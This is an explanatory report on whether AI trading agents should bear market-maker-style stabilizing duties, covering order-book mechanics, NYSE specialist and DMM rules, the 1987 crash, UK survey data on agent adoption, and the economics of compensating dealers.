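# Whether AI agents in critical systems should carry stabilizing duties like those of market makers

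## What market makers do and why AI agents are compared with them

A market maker is a dealer that continuously offers to buy and sell something, usually a share or a bond, and earns the difference between its two prices. Investors rely on market makers because buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment. Somebody who wants to sell at eleven o'clock can sell to the dealer, which can then sell to a buyer at noon. But a dealer that is free to stop trading has good reasons to do so when prices fall fast. Stock exchanges have therefore long required certain dealers to keep buying and selling when others withdraw, and have given them privileges in return.

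An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions, such as trades, with little or no human approval of each one. If agents come to do much of the trading, their conduct in a falling market will matter as much as the dealers' conduct did. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all respond alike, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). One possible answer is a stabilizing duty, a binding requirement to act against a disturbance, for example by buying when prices fall sharply. So far, no known law imposes such a duty specifically on AI agents.

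### A small order book

Most exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. Here is one for an invented company whose shares trade at about $10.

| Side | Price | Shares, all traders | Of which the market maker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $10.06 | 500 | 400 |
| Offer | $10.04 | 300 | 250 |
| Offer | $10.02 | 200 | 150 |
| Bid | $9.98 | 200 | 150 |
| Bid | $9.96 | 300 | 250 |
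| Bid | $9.94 | 500 | 400 |
| Bid | $9.50 | 2,000 | 0 |

A bid is a standing promise to buy at a stated price, and an offer is a standing promise to sell. The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best offer, here four cents. Depth is the number of shares on the list at and near the best prices. A market is liquid when traders can buy or sell a large amount quickly without moving the price much, which requires both a narrow spread and enough depth.

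Someone who sells 100 shares into this book gets $9.98 for each. Someone who sells 1,000 uses up the three best bids and receives $9,954, a little over $9.95 a share. Without the market maker, bids for only 200 shares remain between $9.98 and $9.94, so the other 800 sell at $9.50. The seller receives $9,591, and the last traded price falls about 5%, though nothing has happened to the company.

The spread before that second sale was still four cents, because a few other traders had bids at $9.98 and offers at $10.02. A spread can be narrow even when the order book is nearly empty. Officials still watch spreads because they are easy to observe. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites normal spreads alongside its judgement that the market for British government bonds (gilts) has functioned well.

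A market maker's ideal day is uneventful. It repeatedly buys 100 shares at $9.98 and sells them at $10.02, earning $4 each time.

One is inventory risk, the chance that the price moves while the dealer holds shares it has bought and not yet sold. In the sale of 1,000 shares, the market maker bought 800 for $7,963. If the price falls to $9.70 before it can resell them, it loses $203. At four cents a share, it has to buy and sell roughly another 5,000 shares to earn that back. A dealer with too much stock usually lowers both its bid and its offer to attract buyers and put off sellers. This is prudent, but it also moves the quoted price down, the same direction the selling pushes it.

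The other is adverse selection, a market maker's loss from trading with people who know more than it does. Suppose a seller has learned that the company is about to lose its largest customer and that the shares will soon be worth $9.50. The market maker loses 48 cents, twelve times the spread, on every share it buys from this seller at $9.98. It cannot tell the informed seller from someone raising cash for a new roof, so all it can do is set a spread wide enough that its profits on ordinary trades cover its losses on informed ones.

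Both risks grow in a crash. Prices move further while the dealer holds its stock, and a sudden wave of sellers is more likely to know something the dealer doesn't. A market maker with no obligations will then widen its spread, offer to trade smaller amounts, or cancel all its quotes and wait. Any one dealer can do this without much harm, but if all of them do it within the same minute, sellers are left with the bid at $9.50.

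### How a fall in prices feeds on itself

When dealers withdraw, it is dangerous largely because other traders may have to sell just then. Economists call behavior pro-cyclical when it reinforces a movement already under way, and the usual example involves borrowed money.

A fund with £10 million of its own borrows £40 million and buys £50 million of bonds. Its risk limit caps its holdings at five times its own money. Bond prices then fall by 4%. The bonds are now worth £48 million and the debt has not changed, so the fund's own money is down to £8 million and its holdings are six times that. To get back to five times, it must sell £8 million of bonds, a sixth of its holdings, after a 4% fall in prices.

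What happens next depends on liquidity. If the sale pushes prices down by a further 1%, the fund loses another £400,000 and has to sell £1.6 million more. Each round of selling is much smaller than the last, and the selling soon stops. In a thinner market, the same £8 million sale might push prices down by 5%. The fund then loses £2 million and must sell another £8 million, as much as the first time. Falling prices force holders to sell to stay within their risk limits, which pushes prices down again, although nobody has broken a rule or made a mistake.

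Something similar seems to have happened in 2026. The Bank of England reported market intelligence that hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily) had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields by cutting their borrowing. A bond's yield rises when its price falls. The spillover to other markets was limited, but the Bank noted that many of these funds pursue similar strategies in several countries. It warned that in a severe stress their selling could amplify market moves and pass losses back to the banks that lend to them.

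Funds with the same strategy hit their limits together, which makes people think of AI agents. Agents built on the same few models and fed the same news might decide to sell together even if no limit forced them to. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the British financial system, considered this in November 2026. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee looked at what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, and that the resulting pressures could arise even if each system does what its owner intended. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this problem.

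### How far AI agents act in finance now

Very few AI agents trade. The best evidence is a survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Bank ran it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance, and published it on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the main figures. The survey received answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents.

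Of those 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions that people make, 46% used agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which can start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement. The percentages overlap because one firm can use several kinds of agent.

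The headline figure of 80% is therefore a poor measure of the use of AI agents in trading. Software that advises a person who then decides is hardly an AI agent in the sense used here, and 2% of 105 firms is about two firms. Even the 46% figure is weak evidence about markets, because the most common agents were for office productivity and coding. DIGIT reports the figure most relevant to trading, which is that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments, including plans for the coming year.

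*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also relays a Financial Times story that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, found traders who expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue and partly because clients value human relationships. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarizes a global survey which found that over half of financial firms are experimenting with agents and around 21% are past the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly financial technology companies that use agents for well-defined, repeatable tasks.

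The British survey relied on firms' descriptions of themselves, and the regulators presented the results as evidence only about the firms that took part. A further 14% of the full-survey firms planned to introduce agents within a year. The share of surveyed firms using AI of any kind rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, although DIGIT reports the regulators' warning that the samples differ. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee's view in November was that agents still played a limited part in systemically important functions, and that safeguards should develop as firms give agents more authority.

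In the survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and three companies accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. These figures are weak evidence that agents would all sell together, since two agents that run in the same data centre need not trade alike. They are better evidence that many agents could fail together. As 凤凰网 points out, a faulty update at one supplier could hit several institutions at once, and a market that depended on agents for its bids could lose many of those bids in the same minute.

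A stabilizing duty would thus apply to very few trading agents for now. This has the advantage that few firms have yet built a business that depends on not having such a duty, but it also means regulators have almost no record of how these agents behave in a real crash.

### Four requirements that are easy to confuse

When people say that AI agents should not destabilize a market, they may have any of four requirements in mind:

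1. Act against the disturbance: buy when the price falls sharply, sell when it jumps.
2. Stay present: keep a bid and an offer in the order book.
3. Do not amplify: refrain from selling into a fall or buying into a surge.
4. Stop when told: cease trading when the exchange, the regulator or the owner gives the order.

If the price in the earlier order book example slides from $10 towards $9.50, an agent with a duty to act against the disturbance has to buy on the way down, perhaps 100 shares for each fall of 1%. A duty to stay present is easier to meet. The agent can lower its bid from $9.98 to $9.80 to $9.60 as the market drops, unless the rule limits how far, and it buys only if somebody sells to it. An agent under an order not to amplify can hold the shares it has. An agent under an order to stop cancels its bids and offers and does nothing more.

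Only the duties to act against the disturbance and to stay present are affirmative, meaning that they require the agent to do something it might otherwise not do. An agent that its owner has switched off still complies with the rules against amplifying and about stopping. If every owner switches off their agent, all the agents comply with those rules, but the order book is empty. The affirmative duties also cost money in advance, because an agent can buy in a crash only if its owner has kept capital free. This report calls such spare capacity headroom.

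The requirements can also conflict. An agent cannot stay present after being ordered to stop. The fund in the earlier example cannot stay within its limit of five times its own money without selling as prices fall, so a rule against amplifying the fall would force it to borrow less beforehand or break its limit.

Acting against the disturbance is difficult because not every fall in price is a disturbance. If the company has lost its largest customer, $9.50 is the right price. An agent that must buy at $9.98 then loses money to whoever heard the news first and delays the move to the correct price. Staying present costs the agent less, because it can lower its price in response to the news, but this does little to slow a panic.

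The duty would always fall on a firm, because software owns no capital and pays no fines. British regulators already reason this way about agents. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters the authority would use existing rules, such as its regime for senior managers, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing. "A duty on AI agents" is shorthand for a duty on the people who deploy them, who would have to build it into the software.

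### Why financial markets and electricity grids

Hospitals, waterworks and telephone networks are also critical systems, but the comparison with market makers is most useful where three conditions hold. First, many separately owned participants share one system. Second, their actions combine from moment to moment into a single quantity that everyone can observe. Third, each participant can push that quantity back towards balance or further away from it. In a financial market, that quantity is the price.

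In an electricity grid, the quantity to stabilize is the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and a power plant with spare capacity can help to restore it by raising its output. Grids have their own pro-cyclical loop, because if the frequency drops too far, protective devices disconnect generators to save them from damage, which worsens the shortage. Grid engineers know what the frequency should be, so a machine that resists a drop below that value is always pushing in the right direction. Stock exchanges lack this advantage, since nobody can be sure during a crash what a share is worth.

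## The duties of exchange specialists and designated market makers

Until 2008, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigned each of its stocks to a single dealer called the specialist. As brokers, specialists kept and carried out orders that other members of the exchange left with them. As dealers, they traded with their own firm's money, and the exchange expected them to do so when the public had only buyers or only sellers. NYSE then replaced them with designated market makers (DMMs), who have lighter duties and fewer privileges.

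The specialist's duty is probably the best precedent for a stabilizing duty on AI agents, because specialists had to keep a bid in the order book and also, with many qualifications, trade against price movements.

### Where the duty comes from

Section 11(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets exchanges register specialists and restricts what they may do, but Congress never required anyone to buy falling shares. The original text limited specialists' trading for their own accounts to what was reasonably necessary to maintain a fair and orderly market. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress removed that restriction in 1975. It also gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, more room to define specialists' responsibilities as conditions changed. Section 11(b) now mostly covers brokerage.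 For example, specialists may not tell favored members about orders that other members cannot see.

SEC Rule 11b-1 contains the duty to trade. It applies to dealers only through exchanges, by requiring any exchange that registers specialists to put certain provisions in its rulebook. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, one of these is an affirmative obligation to trade or quote when the market needs it. Specialists must "engage in a course of dealings" for their own account that helps to maintain a fair and orderly market. Another is a negative obligation not to trade for their own account unless the market needs it. Both apply only "so far as practicable". The exchange must also set a minimum level of capital for specialists.

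If the exchange finds a "substantial or continued failure" to meet the affirmative obligation, it must suspend or cancel the specialist's registration in one or more stocks. This penalty is a serious threat to a dealer whose income comes from its assigned stocks, but the exchange can impose it only after the harm has occurred. A dealer that withdraws from the market for twenty minutes can also argue that its failure was neither substantial nor continued.

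### What counts as a fair and orderly market

NYSE put the duty in its Rule 104. The version of *Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* filed with the SEC in 2023 equates a fair and orderly market with "price continuity with reasonable depth" and with limiting the effects of temporary mismatches between supply and demand.

Price continuity means that each trade takes place close to the price of the one before. In the earlier order book without its market maker, someone who sold 1,000 shares got only $9.50 a share for the last 800, 44 cents below the trade before. A specialist could have prevented this by buying 200 shares at each of $9.90, $9.80, $9.70 and $9.60. The seller would have received $200 more, and the price would have fallen in steps that other traders had time to notice. The specialist would have ended up with 800 shares, bought for $7,800, with no certainty of being able to resell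 them.

The price still falls in this example. Rule 104 has never required a dealer to defend a particular price. The duty applies to "temporary" mismatches, which excludes a fall that reflects bad news about the company. The dealer often can't tell the two apart until later, so the rule leaves the decision to the dealer's judgement.

The specialist's negative obligation limited trades that would push the price further in the direction it was already moving. NYSE judged a trade's direction by comparing its price with the last different price. After a trade at $10.00, buying at $10.02 is buying on a plus tick, which adds to a rise, while buying at $9.98 counters a fall. One provision of the old Rule 104 used this test. As De Gregorio (2024), a lawyer for NYSE, explained to the SEC, it let specialists move shares from their dealing account to an investment account unless they had bought those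 shares on "non-stabilizing ticks".

This test is convenient for a regulator because it needs only a record of prices and times, and it is also easy to apply to software. Its weakness is that a purchase on a plus tick may be harmless or even useful, for instance when the stock has risen elsewhere and the price on the exchange is out of date.

The NYSE dropped the general negative obligation in 2008, when it turned its specialists into designated market makers for mostly electronic trading. Some narrower limits survived, and the exchange and the SEC have argued about one of them since.

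### "Insofar as reasonably practicable"

Rule 104 qualifies the affirmative obligation several times. DMMs must help to maintain a fair and orderly market "insofar as reasonably practicable". When continuity or depth is lacking, it is "commonly desirable" that they trade for their own account, and only "to a reasonable degree under existing circumstances". NYSE's 2023 proposal would have replaced "it is commonly desirable" with "should" but kept the other qualifications.

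The rule doesn't list what these words excuse. The natural reading is that they excuse a dealer from buying when another purchase would endanger the firm, when news seems to justify the fall, or when its systems have failed. They can't sensibly excuse a dealer merely because it expects to lose money on the trade. Market makers expect to lose money on many trades in a falling market, so that excuse would remove the duty when it is needed.

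Many situations between those cases are unclear. Suppose a dealer has $2 million of capital and has lost $600,000 by noon. A cautious risk manager would say it is no longer reasonably practicable to go on buying, but an exchange official looking at an empty order book would disagree. The wording doesn't settle who is right, and the official has to decide days later, when everybody knows how far the price fell.

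Removing the qualification would not help much, because no private firm can keep a promise to buy without limit, and an honest firm would refuse to make one. But a rule can replace some of the adjectives with numbers, as NYSE has done for the more routine parts of the job.

### What a DMM must do now

In a notice in the Federal Register (2008), NYSE described the new role as balancing DMMs' affirmative responsibilities with more freedom to manage the risks that came with them. The responsibilities would include an obligation to quote at the national best bid and offer, which are the highest bid and the lowest offer across American exchanges.

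The 2023 text of Rule 104 requires a DMM to quote at those prices for at least the following portions of the trading day. NYSE's proposal that year did not change these minimums. An exchange-traded product is a fund or similar security that trades like a share.

| Security | Minimum share of the day | Equivalent in a day of 6½ hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stock trading fewer than 1 million shares a day | 15% | about 59 minutes |
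| Stock trading 1 million shares a day or more | 10% | 39 minutes |
| Exchange-traded product | 25% | about 98 minutes |

These figures are low, and a DMM may choose when to meet them. A DMM that quotes at the best price through a quiet morning can meet the whole day's percentage before a crash begins at two o'clock. Hidden orders don't count towards the total, but the DMM gets credit for trades in which it supplied the liquidity.

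For the rest of the day, a DMM must keep both a bid and an offer in the book, each displaying at least one round lot, usually 100 shares. For large, actively traded stocks, a new bid may be up to 8% below the national best bid, or up to 20% below it in the first fifteen and last twenty-five minutes of trading. NYSE sets these limits to prevent stub quotes, which are posted at absurd prices only to satisfy a duty to quote.

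For the invented company, the 8% limit lets the DMM bid $9.19 for 100 shares when the best bid is $9.98. That bid would not have helped the person selling 1,000 shares, who found a buyer at $9.50 anyway. If somebody sells to the DMM at $9.19 and no other bid remains, the DMM must post another, but it can measure the next 8% from the last sale and bid $8.46. The rule thus lets the DMM lower its bids as the price falls while buying very little. The pricing rule does not apply while the exchange has halted trading in the stock.

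The numerical requirements are only a minimum, because DMMs must also meet the general duty to maintain a fair and orderly market. A DMM that bid for 100 shares at $9.19 while its stock collapsed would satisfy the pricing rule but might well violate the general duty. To prove that violation, the exchange would again have to establish what was "reasonably practicable".

Software already does much of this stabilizing work, though the duty still belongs to the DMM firm. NYSE's rules let the firm keep a registered device on the trading floor to switch its trading algorithms on or off and to change their preset parameters. The firm must record every message the device sends to the algorithms. These algorithms work within parameters that people have set, whereas an AI agent might choose its own.

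### Opening and closing the market

DMMs have more to do at the start and end of the day, when NYSE matches accumulated orders at a single price in an auction. They must facilitate the opening, the close and any reopening after a halt, which may include supplying their own shares or money.

Suppose the last trade in the invented company's shares was at $10.00, and at four o'clock there are orders to buy 10,000 shares and orders to sell 7,000. Without the DMM, the price might have to rise to $10.30 to attract enough sellers. The DMM can instead sell from its own holdings. At $10.10, perhaps other sellers offer 1,000 more shares, the DMM supplies the remaining 2,000, and the closing price rises by 1% instead of 3%.

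The DMM must choose a closing price at or between the reference price that NYSE last published, here $10.00, and the price at which the waiting orders would clear by themselves, here $10.30. This rule prevents a DMM from setting an arbitrary price, but it can also force the DMM to set a wrong one. A notice from the SEC (2026) gives the example of an exchange-traded product that holds assets worth $25.00 a share and trades at about that price on other exchanges. Its last trade on NYSE was at $25.25, and the waiting orders would clear at $25.30. The DMM must then close it at a price from $25.25 to $25.30, although this is clearly too high.

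NYSE has therefore introduced an exception that lets a DMM go outside the range for these products based on its own calculation of what the underlying assets are worth, provided it documents and supervises the calculation. It is easier to trust a DMM with this discretion because somebody can later check the calculation. NYSE did not extend the exception to ordinary companies' shares, which have no such calculable value.

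### Re-entering the market after an aggressive trade

A market maker usually waits for others to trade against its quotes, but sometimes it buys from somebody else's offer or sells to somebody else's bid. Under Rule 104, this is an Aggressing Transaction if it also moves the price in the direction of the trade. For a purchase, that means a price above both the last differently priced trade and the last differently priced published offer on the exchange.

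DMMs may do this during most of the day, but they must then re-enter on the opposite side. A DMM that has just bought aggressively must offer shares for sale, in an amount "commensurate" with what it bought, at or before a price given in NYSE's guidelines. The aim is to dampen the effect of the DMM's own trade. The DMM must re-enter immediately if the trade was for at least 10,000 shares or $200,000 and took more than half of the published quantity. For example, a DMM that buys 12,000 of the 20,000 shares on offer at $10.06 must immediately start offering shares again.

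The rule used to be more lenient towards a dealer selling down its holdings. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2019), the exchange described the older system, in which sales that reduced a DMM's holdings were "Neutral Transactions" and could be made at any price. The DMM might have to re-enter the market after such a sale, depending on the market's needs. Under the 2019 version, the DMM's position no longer matters, only whether the trade was aggressive. A DMM that aggressively sells unwanted shares to the few remaining bidders now has to enter a bid of its own afterwards.

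This duty is clever, and perhaps the most suitable of all for software, because it doesn't require the dealer to predict anything or decide whether a fall is justified. It applies only to a disturbance the dealer caused, so its cost is roughly proportional to the dealer's conduct, and it does nothing about a crash that other people start.

### The ban on aggressive trades before the close

Rule 104 prohibits a DMM from making an Aggressing Transaction in the last ten minutes of trading if it would set a new high or low for the day on the exchange. Mutual funds use closing prices to value their holdings, so a small trade near the close can have large effects. A DMM that owns 100,000 shares gains $10,000 on paper if it pushes the closing price up by ten cents, which might require buying only a few hundred shares.

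In 2016 NYSE asked the SEC to let it drop the ban, arguing that DMMs lacked the power specialists once had. Citadel Securities, itself a DMM, supported the request and pointed out that NYSE handled only about 24% of trading in its own listed stocks in February 2017. It added that other rules already banned manipulation, and that the ban put DMMs at a disadvantage to competitors who could trade as they liked.

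The SEC rejected NYSE's proposal in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; NYSE MKT LLC; Order Disapproving* (2017). It answered that NYSE still dominated the closing auction in those stocks, whatever its share of trading earlier in the day, and that DMMs could see information about closing orders that others could not. It also objected that NYSE had not properly justified changing the balance between a DMM's benefits and its obligations.

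For anyone drafting a new duty, the most important part of the order is its discussion of the remaining rules, which required judgements about what was "reasonable," "excessive," "appropriate," or "commensurate". The SEC was not persuaded that these rules could replace a clear and enforceable bright-line rule. It therefore doubted that it could rely on the same terms in which most of Rule 104 is written. That doubt seems right for prohibitions, where a line can be drawn in advance. It is much harder to draw one for the duty to buy in a crash, which is presumably why Rule 104 still uses these terms.

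Bright-line rules can also prohibit useful trades, and NYSE gave an example for its 2019 revision. The best bid is $10.01 and the best offer is $10.05. A DMM that already owns shares bids $10.04 to narrow the spread, and a hidden seller accepts. If $10.04 was a new high for the day, the old ban prohibited the trade, although the DMM had only improved the price for a seller. The revised ban covers only trades in which the DMM buys at the posted offer or sells at the posted bid. It has exceptions for matching a better price elsewhere, bringing a price into line with a related asset, and reducing the DMM's own position.

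NYSE tried again in October 2023 with a broader proposal. DMMs would no longer see non-public information about the total of waiting orders while the market was open. In return, NYSE would lift the late-day ban. The re-entry rule would become stricter, requiring a DMM to re-enter in the same size as its aggressive trade rather than in a "commensurate" size. In the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed* (2023), NYSE said it hoped to lower the barriers to becoming a DMM and attract more firms.

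In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Instituting Proceedings to Determine* (2024), the SEC questioned whether NYSE had justified letting DMMs move prices aggressively just before the closing auction. It noted that DMMs would still see private order information before the opening, during halts and after the close. De Gregorio replied for NYSE that the re-entry requirement was the critical safeguard, and that no other market maker had a remotely similar stabilizing obligation. He was arguing his employer's case, but his second point matters because it means that such a duty is rare even among professional market makers.

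NYSE withdrew the proposal on 28 June 2024, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed* (2024). The late-day ban was still in force in February 2026, when NYSE cited it as a model for its new exception covering exchange-traded products.

### Specialists in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. Specialists then had both the affirmative and the negative obligation, and each was the only specialist in its stocks. The duty did not stop the crash even under these conditions, which should have given it the best chance of doing so.

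The Brady Commission, a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash, as did the SEC's staff. The commission found that specialists' conduct varied widely. As a group they bought on the Monday, and many traded against the fall at a heavy cost to themselves. But from the last hours of Monday through Tuesday 20 October, a substantial number did little to counter the trend, and some traded with it.

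The commission thought that some of these specialists had used up their buying power, while others apparently still had money but held back. The commission was fairly understanding about those who held back, since few people would spend their firm's capital on what looked like a hopeless attempt to stop such heavy selling. At least one specialist firm, A. B. Tompane, did not survive on its own. Merrill Lynch, a much larger broker, took it over during the night between the two days.

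The duty seems to have had some effect, though nobody can know how much the specialists would have bought without it. It slowed the fall in some stocks on Monday. It failed on Tuesday because some specialists had money but stayed out of the market, and others had no money to buy with. A stricter rule or a better inspector might have changed the conduct of the first group, but could not have helped the second.

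### What a duty can demand of a firm that may run out of money

To see how quickly a dealer reaches that point, suppose a specialist starts the day with no shares and $2 million of capital, and borrows whatever else it needs. As the price falls from $10, it buys steadily, at a rate of 100,000 shares for every ten cents.

| Price falls to | Shares bought | Average price paid | Loss at that point |
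|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 1 million | $9.50 | $0.5 million |
| $8.00 | 2 million | $9.00 | $2.0 million |
| $7.00 | 3 million | $8.50 | $4.5 million |

When the fall doubles, the loss quadruples, because the dealer owns twice as many shares and has lost twice as much per share on average. If the dealer buys *r* shares for each dollar of decline and the price falls by *D* dollars, its loss is *rD*²/2. This dealer has lost all its capital when the price reaches $8.00, a fall of 20%. If it had twice as much capital, $4 million, it would last only until the price reached about $7.17, a fall of 28%.

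If this share had moved with the Dow in 1987, it would have closed on Monday at $7.74. The dealer would have owned 2.26 million shares, bought at an average of $8.87, and would have been insolvent by more than half a million dollars. But the Dow recovered by nearly 17% over the next two days, which would have brought the share back to about $9.03 by Wednesday evening. If its lenders had let it keep the shares until then, the dealer would have had a profit of roughly $350,000 on them.

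The SEC's Special Study of the securities markets (SEC Historical Society, 1963) raised the problem that a clearing firm could force a specialist to sell regardless of the effect on the market. A former chairman of the exchange testified that clearing firms, which finance specialists and settle their trades, had no obligation to inform the exchange before ordering a specialist in financial difficulty to sell its holdings. Asked whether he would give such an order without knowing if the sales would help to maintain a fair and orderly market, he answered that under those conditions the specialist "has no choice".

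The same study quotes an explanation of another set of orders, which the firm entered because it had to comply with the exchange's own capital requirements. The explanation's writer concluded that no rule had been broken and that the matter should be dropped. The exchange required the dealer both to hold enough capital and to trade in a way that kept the market orderly, and when the two rules conflicted, the capital rule took precedence. This is the same problem as the borrowing limit that forces a fund to sell after prices fall, except that here it affects the dealer who is supposed to take the other side of the trade.

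A duty can't change this order of priority, because neither a firm that has run out of money nor an AI agent trading for it can buy. But a rule can require the firm to prepare. The rule can set how much the firm must buy as the price falls, such as 100,000 shares for every ten cents down to $9.00, and make it set aside the half a million dollars that this might cost. It can also require the firm to arrange credit that lenders may not withdraw after one bad afternoon, and to warn the exchange before its capacity runs out. Within those limits, the regulator could reasonably refuse to accept "insofar as reasonably practicable" as an excuse. Below $9.00, someone with more money would have to take over, or the exchange would have to halt trading.

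## How the duties were paid for and why electronic trading weakened them

A duty to buy in a falling market costs money, so dealers won't accept it without compensation. NYSE compensated its specialists mostly with privileges, which let them earn more than ordinary dealers on calm days. The arrangement worked as long as those profits covered the losses on bad days. Between 2001 and 2008 the privileges lost most of their value, and NYSE lightened the duties.

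### What the specialist received

Each stock had only one specialist, so the specialist faced little competition for the trades that reached the exchange. The specialist also earned commissions on orders it carried out for other brokers and could see the waiting orders, which ordinary investors could not.

This view of the order book was valuable. Suppose a specialist is considering buying 5,000 shares at $9.98. If it can see customers' bids for 20,000 shares at $9.96, it knows it can resell the shares at a loss of two cents each. If the next bid is for 200 shares at $9.50, it knows to lower its own bid before buying. A dealer that can't see the orders has to guess how much it could lose.

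Specialists could also have used this information against their customers. NYSE therefore made them give way to customers' orders at the same price and held them to the negative obligation. When the SEC approved the DMM system in October 2008, it gave the specialists' information advantage as the reason for both restrictions.

### How wide a spread the dealer needs

Simple arithmetic shows what the privileges had to pay for. The half-spread *s* is half the gap between the dealer's bid and offer, or two cents in the earlier order book. The dealer earns about this much on each share it trades. Suppose a fraction *m* of the traders it deals with are informed, and each costs the dealer *L* per share before counting the spread. The dealer's average profit per share is then *s* − *mL*.

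On a calm day, perhaps one trader in ten is informed and costs the dealer 20 cents a share. The dealer breaks even with a half-spread of 2 cents and earns one cent a share with one of 3 cents. In a crash, four traders in ten might be informed, and each might cost the dealer a dollar a share, so the dealer needs a half-spread of 40 cents to break even. If a rule caps the half-spread at 5 cents, the dealer loses an average of 35 cents a share.

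A dealer without a duty would charge the 40 cents or leave. Even 40 cents might not be enough, because a wide spread deters people who merely need cash more quickly than people who know bad news. The informed share *m* then rises, so the dealer needs an even wider spread.

Suppose the dealer with the duty trades a million shares on the bad day and loses $350,000. How long the dealer takes to earn this back depends on its profit per share and trading volume on calm days.

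| Calm-day profit per share | Shares traded per calm day | Calm days needed to pay for one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1,000,000 | 35 |
| 0.2 cents | 1,000,000 | 175 |
| 1 cent | 250,000 | 140 |
| 0.2 cents | 250,000 | 700 |

Before rent and salaries, a dealer that earns a cent a share on a million shares a day makes about $2.5 million over the roughly 250 trading days in a year, enough to cover the losses from about seven bad days. With a fifth of the margin and a quarter of the volume, it makes about $125,000 a year, enough to cover one bad day in almost three years.

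A dealer with only 250,000 shares of business on a calm day can still face a million on the day of a crash, because competitors without a duty can take three-quarters of the trade while it is profitable and leave when it isn't. An AI agent with a stabilizing duty would have the same problem if it competed with agents that had none.

### Thinner margins and lost trust

Until 1997 the NYSE priced most shares in eighths of a dollar, and after that in sixteenths, or 6.25 cents. The narrowest possible spread was then 6.25 cents, a half-spread of just over 3 cents. In the calm-day example above, that half-spread would give the dealer a profit of more than a cent a share, and nobody could undercut the dealer by less than a sixteenth.

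In January 2001, under an SEC order, NYSE finished moving its stocks to prices in whole cents. Competitors could now undercut the specialist and each other by a penny at a time, until the half-spread came close to the 2 cents at which the dealer only breaks even. This lowered trading costs for most small investors, but it also weakened the arrangement in which those investors had been paying for the dealer's losses in a crash.

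Penny prices also made displaying a large order less attractive. Anyone who sees a bid for 50,000 shares at $9.98 can bid $9.99 for a few hundred. If the price then starts to fall, they can sell to the large bidder and lose only a cent a share. In the July 2008 notice that the SEC published, NYSE blamed the smaller price steps for a decline in the number of shares that traders displayed across all American stock markets.

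Some specialists had also abused their position. In March 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay more than $240 million, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, to settle SEC and NYSE charges over trades made between 1999 and 2003. In some trades, a specialist held one customer's order to sell and another's order to buy, and should have matched them. Instead it bought from the seller at, say, $10.00 and sold to the buyer at $10.02, earning two cents a share at no risk. In others, it traded for itself ahead of customers whose orders it was holding.

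These trades broke the negative obligation, since no dealer is needed when a buyer and a seller are already present. The scandal also made the specialists' privileges harder to defend, because they could make these trades only by seeing and handling everyone's orders, the same access that compensated them for their duties.

### The move to electronic trading

The NYSE was still largely manual at that time. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2006), automatic trades made up about 11% of the exchange's volume in 2005. The automatic system accepted orders of up to 1,099 shares, and a customer had to wait 30 seconds before sending another.

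Regulation NMS, a set of rules the SEC adopted in 2005, put slow markets at a disadvantage. It generally barred a market from carrying out a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it protected a displayed price only if traders could get it immediately and automatically. If a person on NYSE's floor had to act on a bid, other markets could ignore that bid, even if it was the best one.

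NYSE responded with the Hybrid Market, which the SEC approved in March 2006. Software took over matching electronic orders, and specialists could run their own trading algorithms. By 2008, the automatic system accepted orders of up to a million shares, according to the SEC's notice that year. The specialists kept their information advantage because NYSE's systems sent incoming orders to their algorithms before other traders could see them.

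But this advantage was worth less each year because trading was moving away from NYSE. The exchange handled about 79% of the volume in its own listed stocks in January 2005 and about 25% in October 2009, according to figures the SEC published in 2010. A specialist's early view of NYSE's orders therefore covered a shrinking part of the market. Specialists also had less business on calm days to help cover their losses in a crash.

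The 2008 reform changed both the privileges and the duties of DMMs. They lost the early look at orders and the role of broker for other people's orders. They also no longer had the negative obligation or had to wait behind customers at the same price. Each stock still had only one DMM, which NYSE called the "carrot", and the "stick" was a minimum quoting requirement, which was low. DMMs had to quote at the best national price for 10% of the day in less active stocks and 5% in more active ones, until NYSE raised the figures to the present 15% and 10% in August 2009.

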